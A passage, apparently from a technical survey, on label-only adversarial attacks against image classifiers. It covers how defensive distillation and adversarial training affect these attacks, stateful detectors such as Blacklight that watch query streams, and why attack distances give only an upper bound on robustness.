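Some defences leave the boundary where it is and only make it harder to find. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, which can make the gradients near an image almost zero, so an attacker who follows gradients gets stuck. This doesn't affect a label-only attacker, because the label depends only on the sign of S(x), the difference between the scores. Multiplying S by a positive number scales its gradient without changing any label. This is why the Boundary Attack still worked on distilled networks in the 2017 tests. Brendel and colleagues also warned that many claims of robustness had been premature, because researchers could not tell a robust model from one that their attacks were too weak to break.

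Adversarial training does move the boundary. Maho and colleagues measured the change needed to halve a network's accuracy, in grey levels per value. For an ordinary ResNet-50, it was 0.10 with gradients and 2.77 with labels alone, compared with 2.56 and 9.88 for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 78% to 61%.

Adversarial training thus increased the distance about 26-fold for the gradient attack but less than fourfold for the label-only one. The ratio between the label-only distance and the minimum fell from 28 on the ordinary network to 4 on the adversarially trained one. On a perfectly flat boundary, this ratio depends only on the number of dimensions and queries, so it should be similar for both networks. The flatter boundaries of adversarially trained networks, described in the section on curvature, may explain some of the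 drop. Rounding may also have hindered the label-only attack more on the ordinary network, where the smallest changes are a fraction of a level.

Reza and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 200 images for untargeted attacks and 200 pairs for targeted ones. CGBA and CGBA-H still reduced the distance, and in the untargeted test they did much better than the older attacks. The researchers suggest that a flatter boundary suits a search guided by the normal.

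*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) tested HopSkipJumpAttack, and versions of it that restrict the search to a few directions, on four adversarially trained models. These included a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds and a wide residual network trained on ImageNet. The restricted attacks remained effective, so adversarial training still only increases the size of the change an attacker needs.

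### Watching the queries

A service can also look for attacks in the sequence of queries. A boundary walk sends hundreds or thousands of images that differ only slightly, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposed in 2019 that services keep a history of queries to detect this pattern. The detector compresses each image into a short code and compares it with earlier codes from the same account.

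*Blacklight* (2020) describes a faster detector that compares queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into short strips and computes a numerical fingerprint, called a hash, for each strip. The detector raises an alarm when an image shares many hashes with an earlier one, often after a few queries.

A fixed security camera produces similar images all day, so similar queries are not always part of an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. The detector takes the class that the model assigned to the first query in a group of similar ones, and tracks that class's score across the group. The defender can see this score even if the attacker cannot. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so successive scores are correlated, whereas the scores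 of separate camera stills should vary independently.

They hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives the share of attack queries each detector caught, then the share of harmless queries it flagged.

| Attack and images | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 28% | 73%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
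| Boundary Attack, ImageNet | 83%, 49% | 42%, 0% | 98%, 9% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 21% | 68%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, ImageNet | 98%, 37% | 50%, 0% | 100%, 4% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. Tuning removed those false alarms, but the detector then missed from a quarter to more than half of the attack queries. Even with a 4% false-alarm rate, the new detector would flag 40,000 of every million harmless queries if a service's traffic resembled the test.

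Lee and colleagues identified attacks within an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. At that speed, a service could stop HopSkipJumpAttack before it finished the 100 probes for its first estimate of the normal. However, attackers have weakened several earlier detectors of this kind by adapting their queries to them.

### An upper bound on the true distance

Researchers also use these attacks to test their own models. A successful attack at distance r proves that the nearest adversarial point is at distance r or less, but does not show how much less. Across the 16 models in *RoBIC*, the distances found using only labels were on average about 20 times those found using gradients. Testing only with labels would therefore have greatly overstated these models' robustness.

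Label-only attacks are still a useful check on gradient attacks. If the label-only attack finds the smaller change, the gradient attack has failed, possibly because the model hides its gradients. Taking the smallest distance found by several attacks also gives a tighter bound than relying on one attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluates robustness this way, using ensembles of attacks that look for the smallest change.

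A count of steps is harder to interpret than a distance. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) includes a simplified boundary attack in a security score for medical models and measures how many steps the attack takes to reach the boundary from 50 random test points. That count depends on the attack's step sizes as well as the model, so smaller steps could make the same model look safer.

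Such a test cannot certify robustness, however many queries the attacker makes. The attacker learns the labels at only finitely many points, and another classifier could give the same labels at all of them and still have an adversarial point much closer to the source. Ruling that out requires a proof that covers every point within a given distance of the source, and such a proof needs more information about the model than its labels.
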